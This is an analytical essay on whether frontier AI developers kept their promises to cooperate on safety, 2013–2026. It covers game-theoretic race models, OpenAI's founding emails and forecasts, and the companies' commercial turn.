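# Promised cooperation and actual conduct among AI developers, 2013–2026

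## Why developers were expected to cooperate, and how their conduct can be judged

Frontier developers are companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time. The few that exist compete for the same customers, researchers and chips. From about 2013 researchers warned that this competition could lead the companies to cut corners on safety by testing less, releasing sooner or leaving out safeguards that take time to build. To prevent this, the companies promised from 2016 onward to cooperate and share safety findings, and OpenAI said it would help a safer rival build artificial general intelligence first.

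### The companies

Google DeepMind is the oldest of the five developers that matter most here. It was founded in London in 2010 as DeepMind. Google bought it in 2014, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns all of it. Meta, the owner of Facebook, opened its AI laboratory in 2013, and Mark Zuckerberg controls the company through his shareholder votes. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. A nonprofit foundation still controls the commercial company that grew out of it. The foundation's holding was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Microsoft has a large minority stake in the company. Musk left OpenAI and in 2023 founded xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI.

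Former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety founded Anthropic in 2021. On 19 November 2026 it became the first of the leading model developers to list on the stock market, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Its control structure is unusual. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, one special share lets a trust elect most of the board, and another gives the seven founders a combined 50.1% of the votes.

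These companies are only loosely rivals. Google owns around 13% of Anthropic and Amazon nearly 15%, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. These are ordinary investments and purchases, not cooperation on safety. They probably change the incentives a little, because Google, as a shareholder, loses less if Anthropic beats it than it would without its stake.

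### Why a careful firm can lose

Two haulage firms that drive the same route would both prefer that every driver gets a night's sleep, because crashes kill people, bring in the police and scare off customers. But if one firm's drivers skip the rest stop, it delivers first and wins contracts from the other until the other's drivers skip it too. The firms then share the market as before, but with more crashes.

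AI developers face the same kind of problem in race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to spend less time or money on safety because a rival may get ahead. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) described this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it would do better by not cooperating. Here are some invented numbers for what one haulage firm earns.

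| | Competitor rests its drivers | Competitor skips rest |
|---|---|---|
| Firm rests its drivers | a = 3 | b = 0 |
| Firm skips rest | c = 4 | d = 1 |

Let p be the probability, in the firm's own estimate, that its competitor rests its drivers. In the set-up that Askell and colleagues use, resting is the rational choice if

$$pa + (1-p)b > pc + (1-p)d$$

With these numbers, the left side comes to 3p and the right side to 3p + 1. Skipping earns 1 more whatever the firm believes about its competitor, so both firms skip and earn 1 each when they could have earned 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that customers can find out which firm skips, and leave it if a careful one is available, so that the 4 falls to 2. The inequality then holds whenever p is above one half, so the firms can reach the good outcome, but only if each trusts the other enough.

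Askell and colleagues used this to identify five changes that make cooperation easier: trust rises, all firms gain more when everyone is careful, a careful firm loses less when others are careless, a careless firm gains less when others are careful, and all firms lose more when everyone is careless.

AI developers can move faster by taking less care. "If your competitor is racing toward AI and you don't, they will crush you," Musk said in 2017, as quoted in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017). OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, that it was concerned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", a line that *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites as evidence of the danger. In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its safeguards "could slow our capability gains"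 compared with rivals that work without such limits. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which quotes the prospectus, also reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, which helps explain the worry. By that figure, a company that held back new models for half a year would put most of its revenue at risk.

### Why people expected cooperation anyway

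None of this makes a race to the bottom inevitable, and some of the premises are shaky. The argument assumes that being first is worth a lot, but Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, since late entrants can copy the leader's research and wait until the rules are clear. They also note that drug companies want to be early too, and argue that these companies don't race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers have raised the minimum standard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that competition among AI developers does not invariably reduce safety, and that anyone who claims it did in a given case has to show it for that case.

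There were also positive reasons to expect cooperation. Firms that agree on a level of safety can still compete on everything else. They also deal with each other repeatedly, so each can reward good conduct and retaliate against bad. Other industries had cooperated on safety with some success. American nuclear operators have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. The chemical industry's equivalent, Responsible Care, has a poorer reputation, and Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because no regulator backed it with real sanctions. That is a reason to doubt how much AI companies' promises will achieve, since most of them are voluntary.

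Fear of catastrophe might be enough on its own to make competing developers hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that each choose a speed, from a full stop to a maximum, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate regardless of what they do. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium (a state in which neither firm gains by changing course alone), and a firm in the lead will at some point pause until safety or its rival catches up. In a middle range, both patterns are equilibria, and a credible promise could plausibly make a difference there by changing what each firm expects of the other. Because the model has only two firms and a fixed rate of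 safety progress, it is better evidence of what is possible than of what these five companies will do.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and argues that racing does not benefit the racer at all, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race too. OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

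### Forecasts, promises and proposals

It is easy to blame a company for failing to do something it never said it would do. A forecast, like Musk's remark about racing, is what someone thought would happen. If it turns out to be wrong, the person who made it has not broken a promise. A risk warning in a prospectus is not a promise either, so when Anthropic tells investors that its safeguards may slow it down, it has not committed to going slower.

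A developer's promises can be judged by whether it did what it committed to do. The clearest example of such a promise is the assist clause in OpenAI's Charter, in which OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, a value-aligned and safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

A proposal is something other people wanted developers to adopt. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggested that developers form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, and police each other through it. Developers would not break a promise by ignoring this suggestion. Readers can judge a proposal by whether anyone adopted it and whether it would have worked.

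Some texts fall between a promise and a proposal. Under the race-avoidance principle, one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards". Because it uses "should" and addresses AI teams in general, the principle is at most a weak promise by those who signed and a proposal to everyone else, though Askell and colleagues wrote that the principles commit their signatories to avoiding an arms race.

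### Four questions for a promise

A promise is easier to judge if it is specific enough to test. Askell and colleagues point out that when an agreement is unclear, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it, in which case the other parties cannot respond to a breach. A promise to "actively cooperate" has this problem, because a company could claim to have kept it by sending two people to a workshop once a year. A promise to publish a test report before every release is much harder to evade.

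Many promises are conditional, so judging them requires asking whether the condition has been met. OpenAI can neither keep nor break the assist clause until another project comes close to AGI. Anthropic's position on slowing down also seems to be conditional. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, concluded that the company will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Awkwardly, the company that made the promise often also decides whether its condition has been met.

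A company may keep a promise late, in part, or in letter but not in spirit. It may also withdraw the promise before having to act on it. Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy in February 2026. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts how Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, defended the change to TIME by saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Openly withdrawing a promise differs from breaking it, but anyone who had relied on the promise is no better off.

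Whether the company would have done the same without its promise is the hardest of the four questions and probably the most important. Unsafe products drive away customers and bring lawsuits and new regulation, so a company has reasons to be careful even if it has promised nothing. In Conn's article, John Havens of the engineers' association IEEE argued that companies that take time over safety standards find new ways to build trust in their products. If he is right, a developer that keeps its promise to test a model thoroughly may be doing so because testing is good for business, and would have tested it anyway.

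### Three grades of cooperation

Developers give up the least when they cooperate by sharing information. For example, a company that discovers a trick that gets its model to give dangerous answers can warn its competitors, whose models may have the same flaw, and lose little more than some secrecy.

Working or testing together takes more effort and carries more risk. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, which took staff time and gave each company the chance to publish embarrassing results about a direct competitor.

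Yielding requires the greatest sacrifice, because a company gives up a lead, a release or a market that it could have kept. Askell and colleagues mention a modest case, in which a firm forgoes revenue by refusing to build a certain kind of facial recognition system because it might undermine civil rights. Honoring the assist clause would be the extreme case.

These grades differ mainly in b, the payoff in the haulage table to a firm that is careful while its competitor is not. A firm that shares a warning loses almost nothing if its competitors share none in return, but a firm that pauses alone may lose the market. A long record of shared research is therefore weak evidence that the same companies would ever yield, and a single score for "cooperation" would hide this difference.

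The grading is imperfect. Conn asked how research teams could check each other's work without revealing trade secrets, and some safety findings also help build better models, so a company that shares them gives up an advantage. A company may also lose little by yielding if it was already behind or its model wasn't ready.

### What the evidence cannot show

Most of the evidence comes from company publications and news reporting. Executives may have privately agreed or refused to hold back a model without outsiders learning of it. A firm's newest capabilities can also stay hidden until release. Fudenberg and Koh found that this makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. It also means that a company can appear to pause while it races internally.

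Motives are just as hard to judge. Anthropic's stated reason for competing, quoted in Lansing's *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026), is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the front than to leave that position to less careful ones. A sincere company would write that, but so would one that wanted a respectable reason to race. Statements may also vary with their audience. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic, writing for investors, played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, whereas in a public statement one would look for exaggeration. A company can also neglect safety without any motive for doing so. Askell and colleagues note that some may fail to foresee the consequences of spending very little on safety.

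Nobody can observe what would have happened without a given promise, such as OpenAI's 2018 Charter. The closest substitute is to compare developers that made a promise with developers that did not, or one developer before and after it made a promise. These comparisons are weak because they involve only five companies, which hire from the same small pool of people and watch each other closely. A developer that promised nothing may have behaved well only because the others had made promises.

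## 2013–2019: models of a race between AI developers

Five companies are too few for clean comparisons, but a researcher can use a mathematical model to change one feature of a race and hold the rest constant. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, working at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, built such a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and several later models extend its model or drop one of the assumptions.

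### Capability, safety and enmity

Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so more precautions lower its score. The team with the highest score wins the race by building the first AI.

The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster, so a winner with safety 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one, which would hit every team. The other teams' safety levels make no difference because those teams never finish.

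A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster if e = 1.

### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by a gap Δ, and the leader sets its safety at s. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, and its AI would then work with a probability of almost s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the runner-up. Overtaking pays if

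$$s-\Delta > (1-e)s, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e before the runner-up has any reason to undercut it. It would lose the race if it went higher, and since it is already winning, going lower would only add risk. If Δ/e exceeds 1, the leader takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. For a gap of 0.2, the formula gives the following results.

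| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

When enmity is 0.4 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety level to just under 0.3 to win, and its payoff would also be just under 0.3. Losing gives it 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it doesn't try to overtake. If the leader had chosen 0.6, the runner-up would have overtaken, because winning with a safety level of almost 0.4 would have given it almost 0.4, compared with 0.36 from losing.

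The leader can end up less safe than the formula predicts. If the runner-up takes no precautions, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, whatever the level of enmity, and neither team can then do better by changing only its own safety level. The formula gives the safest of the possible equilibria, which seems reasonable if the leader sets its level first and the runner-up reacts.

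### More teams and more information

Each team starts the race with a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability matter more than anything a team can gain by skipping precautions. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these chances of disaster.

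| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest case throughout, because a team that knows nothing can't tell whether the contest is close enough to make cutting corners worthwhile. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that danger increases the more teams know about each other. The last row is an exception to that claim, as the paper acknowledges. When enmity and μ are both low, a team that knows only its own weakness takes risks, whereas a team that also knows its rival's capability may find that it has room to be careful.

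Adding teams raises the chance of disaster when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and when every team knows every team's capability. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the chance. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

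The paper's practical advice is to reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, and to encourage teams to merge. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds a promise to share extreme profits into the same framework.

### Five factors and four strategies

Askell and colleagues cite this race to the bottom, but they base their argument on the simpler kind of payoff table used in the haulage firms example. Here are their names for the five factors that make cooperation easier, with an example of what could cause each.

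| Factor | Change that helps | What could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Companies reveal their plans and conduct |
| Shared upside | a rises | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | b rises | Joint research yields usable safety solutions |
| Low advantage | c falls | Regulators fine careless firms |
| Shared downside | d falls | Customers and courts punish unsafe products |

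In Askell and colleagues' model, enmity between companies makes it worse to lose to a careless rival, which lowers b (the payoff from being careful when the rival is careless). A close race makes it more tempting to exploit a careful rival, which raises c (the payoff from being careless when the rival is careful). Companies that expect to be exploited in this way trust each other less.

Askell and colleagues propose four strategies to change these quantities. One is to correct false beliefs, for example that safety risks can wait or that the companies' interests conflict more than they do. Another is to work together on problems whose solutions everyone can use, such as shared datasets for safety research, common benchmarks and defenses against faked media. Companies could also open themselves to scrutiny by explaining release decisions, admitting outside visitors or paying people to find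 flaws. Askell and colleagues prefer to increase this openness gradually, so that a company would gain little by cheating at any single step. Finally, companies, governments and donors could reward high standards with praise, money or early access to new computing hardware, and penalize low ones. Most of this requires less sacrifice than yielding, so a company could follow much of the advice without ever giving up a lead.

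Companies need these strategies only if customers, courts and regulators don't already make them careful enough. Askell and colleagues argue that these incentives are weaker for AI companies than in other industries:

- Buyers can't judge how safe a neural network is, and learning from accidents is no use if the accident is irreversible. The companies and regulators often can't measure the danger either.
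- Much of the harm falls on people who aren't customers. A defendant whom a court's risk-scoring software treats unfairly did not buy the software.
- A company can lose only what it owns, so it has little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one a hundred times larger.
- Companies can move to another country, which makes national rules harder to enforce.

This argument assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues don't believe that, but adopt it as a worst case. They warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can make them behave that way. Their account of incentives is plausible, but they did not measure how any AI company had responded to competition.

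### If the best team can lose

In the 2013 model the highest score wins with certainty. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck in. Their players are two states, and each one's performance k is again its capability minus its safety. State i beats state j with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}}$$

where e is now the mathematical constant and m is "decisiveness". A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, but 98% if m is 20. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

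This changes the result about information. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is less dangerous when both sides know each other's capability than when each knows only its own, unless decisiveness is high, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. When luck matters more, discovering a wide gap in capability reduces both sides' risk-taking more than discovering a narrow one increases it. However, they expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. That describes frontier AI models fairly well, so shared knowledge may not make a race to build them safer.

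*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models a contest decided partly by luck, but lets each country choose between racing and a moratorium. In its main version, a country that races still keeps a safety level of 0.85. The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to choose the moratorium.

### If the race has many rounds

In a one-off game, teams choose only once, so they can't reward or punish each other for what they did earlier. Askell and colleagues point out that such games make cooperation look harder than it probably is, unless AI progress comes in a sudden leap that leaves no time to respond.

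In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams work through a series of development rounds. Careful teams pay extra and move more slowly, while each careless team alone bears the risk it creates. This assumption fits a scandal that ruins one company better than a disaster that affects everyone. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) also partly drops the assumption of a single winner. Teams split the market's benefit in proportion to their speed, so a careful team earns something before the race ends, although there is still a prize for finishing.

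*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports what people do in a repeated race like this, and calculates when caution can last. Two players who are always careful earn 59 each on average. A player who is always careless against a careful rival expects 121.6(1 − p), where p is the probability that an accident wipes out its earnings. Caution is therefore stable only if

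$$59 \geq 121.6(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p \geq 0.515$$

Below that threshold, if players can only be always careful or always careless, both end up careless, even when this carries nearly a 50% chance of ruin. Above p = 0.921, only caution is stable, and between the two thresholds either pattern can last. As the title suggests, players who had fallen behind tended to choose the unsafe option. The runner-up in the 2013 worked example also sets its safety lower than the leader does.

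*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies and has frontier language models play it. The models' policies were more extreme than the human players'. Neither experiment is strong evidence about companies, whose managers face shareholders, courts and much larger stakes.

### If both firms keep earning and watching

The three-part pattern is the one that Fudenberg and Koh found in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the race has no finish line and both firms earn profits throughout. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster, then has two thresholds:

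$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-g)\alpha$$

When danger is below the lower threshold, firms that start level with safety can't sustain pacing, which means holding development to the speed of safety research. When it is above the upper threshold, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make restraint worthwhile.

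In one example, the danger is 0.9. A leader that slows down against a rival that never does earns 0.3396 times its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 times if it races. Slowing down lowers its earnings by only about 1.5%, but a firm that cares only about profit won't do it.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that cannot resume development once they stop. When further development raises the chance of disaster faster than it raises a firm's profits, the firm wants to stop if its rival will too. If each firm sees the other's decisions immediately, neither continues past that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too.

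If news travels slowly enough, racing until disaster is also an equilibrium. Trust matters similarly. When each firm thinks its rival is probably a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster.

This reverses much of the 2013 warning about information. In a one-off race, a team can use knowledge of a rival only to decide how much risk to take, whereas in a continuing race a firm can also use it to respond to the rival's restraint. Transparency can still do harm when trust is moderate. Faster detection may lead each firm to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, which can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early.

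### If safety does more than slow a team down

Askell and colleagues allow for safety work to add some speed, but assume it adds less than other uses of the money. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe analyze when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier version in which safety and research complement each other, and a larger gap between the players lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. This differs from the 2013 model, where a larger known gap never makes the leader less safe, and it means the advice to welcome a clear leader may fail when enmity is high.

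Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They confirm that splitting an industry among more firms raises existential risk. They also find that above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below that size.

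*Cooperating against Catastrophe* and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) both treat the rate of safety progress as fixed, so neither model can show how much the companies would gain by doing safety research together.

### What cooperation should look like from outside

If the 2013 model is right, a leader should take more precautions as its lead grows and fewer as a rival catches up. Companies that are more hostile to each other, for example through lawsuits and battles over staff, should also take less care. Based on the analysis by Askell and colleagues, one would expect to find companies that pay to prove their good conduct, open up in stages, and lose customers or court cases when they are careless. In the repeated games, the company that has fallen behind is the one to watch.

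The key evidence for assessing the models in *Racing to Ruin* is whether any company stops before confirming that the others have. If all the companies say they would stop if their rivals did, but none stops, each may be waiting for another to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* implies that companies should let outsiders see their unreleased models, for instance through evaluators based inside the company, because secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. In the paper's model, when the firms are unequal, the leader slows first while the follower keeps developing at full speed until it catches up, after which both limit themselves to the pace of safety research. An observer might therefore accuse the follower of cheating when it is actually cooperating. But if capabilities are already too far ahead of safety, the leader doesn't slow down at all.

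## 2014–2021: forecasts of cooperation or commercial race, checked against events

The formal models start with teams that are already racing. In the mid-2010s it wasn't obvious that AI developers would race. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu presented their latest work at conferences and posted papers online, much as academics did, and the companies gave away some of their software for building AI systems. People could reasonably expect this openness to last, expect a commercial race, or think the outcome depended on how costly and how controllable AI turned out to be.

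Few of the well-known statements from these years are strict forecasts, with a testable claim and a date or probability. Many are hopes or warnings, and it would be unfair to mark a warning as wrong when people may have heeded it. "Race" is also ambiguous, because companies can compete to build the best model without neglecting safety. Someone who predicted the competition did not necessarily predict that companies would neglect safety.

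### Expectations of cooperation

*OpenAI Email Archives* collects emails between OpenAI's founders that became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. On 22 November 2015, less than three weeks before the launch, co-founder Greg Brockman told Musk he hoped OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group, looking to collaborate widely". He thought this was also the best way to become a leading research institution. Brockman was describing an aim and a recruiting strategy, so events can't prove him right or wrong.

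Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes a more testable claim, which Altman made in an interview about the launch. He expected OpenAI's technology to surpass human intelligence and said, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." This was partly a promise about his own organization, but as a forecast it was wrong. OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 and sold access to GPT-3 in 2020 instead of publishing the model. In 2023 it disclosed very little about how it had built GPT-4, citing both competition and safety.

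In January 2018 Brockman told Musk in an email that OpenAI believed it was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years (OpenAI, 2024, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*). Solving safety would have removed much of the danger of racing, but nobody had done so by January 2021.

The researchers whom Conn interviewed in 2017 were more cautious. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, thought cooperation would be quite hard and policing it difficult. The philosopher Patrick Lin thought AI researchers, who came from many fields, would have to develop a shared culture first. Craw's remark comes closest to a forecast, but she gave no date and no way to check it. Duettmann's (2017) report on a policy meeting, *Artificial General Intelligence*, listed cooperation in the period before AGI as one of three high-risk scenarios. This shows that the participants were worried, but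 they did not predict what the companies would do.

What developers said about themselves would have made cooperation seem more likely than it was. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) used only published information and counted 45 projects trying to build AGI. Most of the corporate projects did not state profit as a goal, though Baum presumed that many of them sought it. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated this caution and found many projects that the first survey had missed.

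None of these people clearly predicted that the leading developers would cooperate. They wanted cooperation, and some worked for it, but they don't seem to have been confident it would happen.

### Expectations of a race

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. His claim that AI could not be stopped has no deadline, so only someone who stopped its development could refute it. His remark about Google is a preference, but he evidently expected Google to build AI first unless someone else got there sooner.

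In February 2016 Musk put rough numbers on this fear, writing that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" might not pass 50% within two to three years but would likely pass 10%. By February 2019 DeepMind had not built anything that most people would call a general intelligence. The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. If Musk meant 10%, he scores 0.01, which is very good. If he meant nearly 50%, he scores close to 0.25, the same as someone who always guesses 50%. It's hard to hold him to either number because he didn't settle on one or define a "deep mind".

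Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who campaigned for openness in AI, predicted in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the first human-level AI would need computing on a scale that only a few institutions could afford. He wrote of "the race to human-level AI" as though it were already under way. His prediction about computing has held up well so far, since only a handful of companies can train frontier models.

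OpenAI's founders reached a similar view in 2017 through their own experiments training an AI to play the video game Dota 2. In July, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's lead scientist, sent Musk and Brockman a memo on "the business of building AGI". He estimated that Google's research group Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics chips, while OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000. He said OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially every year.

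Sutskever was right about spending, but the memo's forecasts of technical progress were wrong. He expected that within three years researchers would completely solve robotics, and AI would prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions. None of this had happened by July 2020. He also believed that AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware, which nobody can check until someone builds AGI.

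A nonprofit that depends on donations can't easily increase its spending exponentially. Nine days after the memo, Brockman proposed three stages for OpenAI: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company that did research and built hardware from 2018, and eventually a government project, whose date he wrote as two question marks. OpenAI created the for-profit company in March 2019, over a year later than planned and without a hardware business, and no government has taken over the project.

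On 31 January 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He was writing in an email thread titled "Top AI institutions today", in which a colleague had shared a chart of papers accepted at a leading conference. Brockman objected that a count of papers understated OpenAI's strength because OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write them, and he turned out to be right about the measure. Musk wanted Tesla, his car company, to take over OpenAI. He forwarded a proposal for this, commenting that Tesla was the only path that could "hope to hold a candle to Google", as Entrepreneur quotes him, though he called the chance of success small even with Tesla. OpenAI and Anthropic have since become serious rivals to Google without Tesla's help.

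*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), published on 6 August, was the most detailed forecast of the period and described the next five years one year at a time. It predicted that in 2022 OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind would all have enormous models trained on images and video as well as text, typically adapted to answer questions or chat. In 2023 the hype would be "insane", venture capital would pour into startups, and revenue would be high enough to recover the cost of training within a year or so. By 2024 the US and China would be fighting over chips with export controls.

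Kokotajlo correctly predicted the commercial boom more than a year before ChatGPT's release. His essay is good evidence that someone could foresee a market with several competing developers. But it provides almost no evidence about how they would treat each other, because he didn't say whether the labs would cut corners to get ahead or might agree not to.

### Expectations that depended on conditions

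Nick Bostrom, who co-developed the 2013 model, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In it he warned of the same danger and recommended collaboration as a remedy, but gave no date by which a race would start.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) expected more openness among developers to be mostly good for society in the short term, with complex effects in the longer term. He thought openness about safety methods was plausibly good throughout. Openness about science and source code could bring competitors closer together around the time advanced AI arrived, so that a team that slowed down for safety might lose. The gap between teams plays a similar role in the 2013 model.

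Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, made a sharper version of the argument days after OpenAI's launch. He imagined a careful developer, Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and a careless one, Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Good can win only if he has a head start, perhaps because the best researchers join him. If he publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the testing.

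Alexander's conclusion depends on a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it too quickly for anyone to react, and on such an AI being difficult to control. He granted that if progress is slow and control is easy, sharing AI widely stops any one owner from gaining too much power. After speaking to people in the field, he also reported "a competition that was heating up", which was an early observation about 2015 rather than a forecast.

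In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the published emails sent Alexander's essay to Musk and asked for his counter-arguments. Sutskever accepted the essay's reasoning for the case where a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. He wrote that as AI got closer, "it will make sense to start being less open", but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup". About three weeks after the launch, at least two founders privately expected to stop sharing everything, a practice Altman had just publicly presented as permanent.

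The Prague company GoodAI held workshops on how to avoid the dangers of an AI race. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership wrote up the one in Tokyo in October 2017. Its participants thought that companies were competing over talent and narrow AI, which does one kind of task, but that this was not a winner-takes-all race. They assumed that such a race, toward an AGI able to improve itself, would become widely recognized at some point, "possibly 15 years" later, around 2032.

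The participants listed alternatives to each assumption. Progress might remain gradual, or a few important ideas might let a small group overtake a well-funded one. Some participants doubted that avoiding a race was desirable, because they thought competition makes people focus and brings out the best solutions. The alternatives cover most possible outcomes, so the list can hardly turn out wrong, but the 15-year assumption is specific enough to check. Journalists and executives were openly describing an AI race by early 2023, ten years sooner than the workshop assumed. It is still unknown whether the winner will take everything.

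Musk's best-known forecast was also conditional. On 26 December 2018 he gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". He added that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". People often quote the 0% without the condition, which makes the forecast look worse than it was.

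### The commercial turn

In late 2018 OpenAI did at least some of its computing at Google, the company its founders most wanted to beat. On 17 December, Altman told Musk he was working on a deal to move that computing to Microsoft. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money but limited their returns. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

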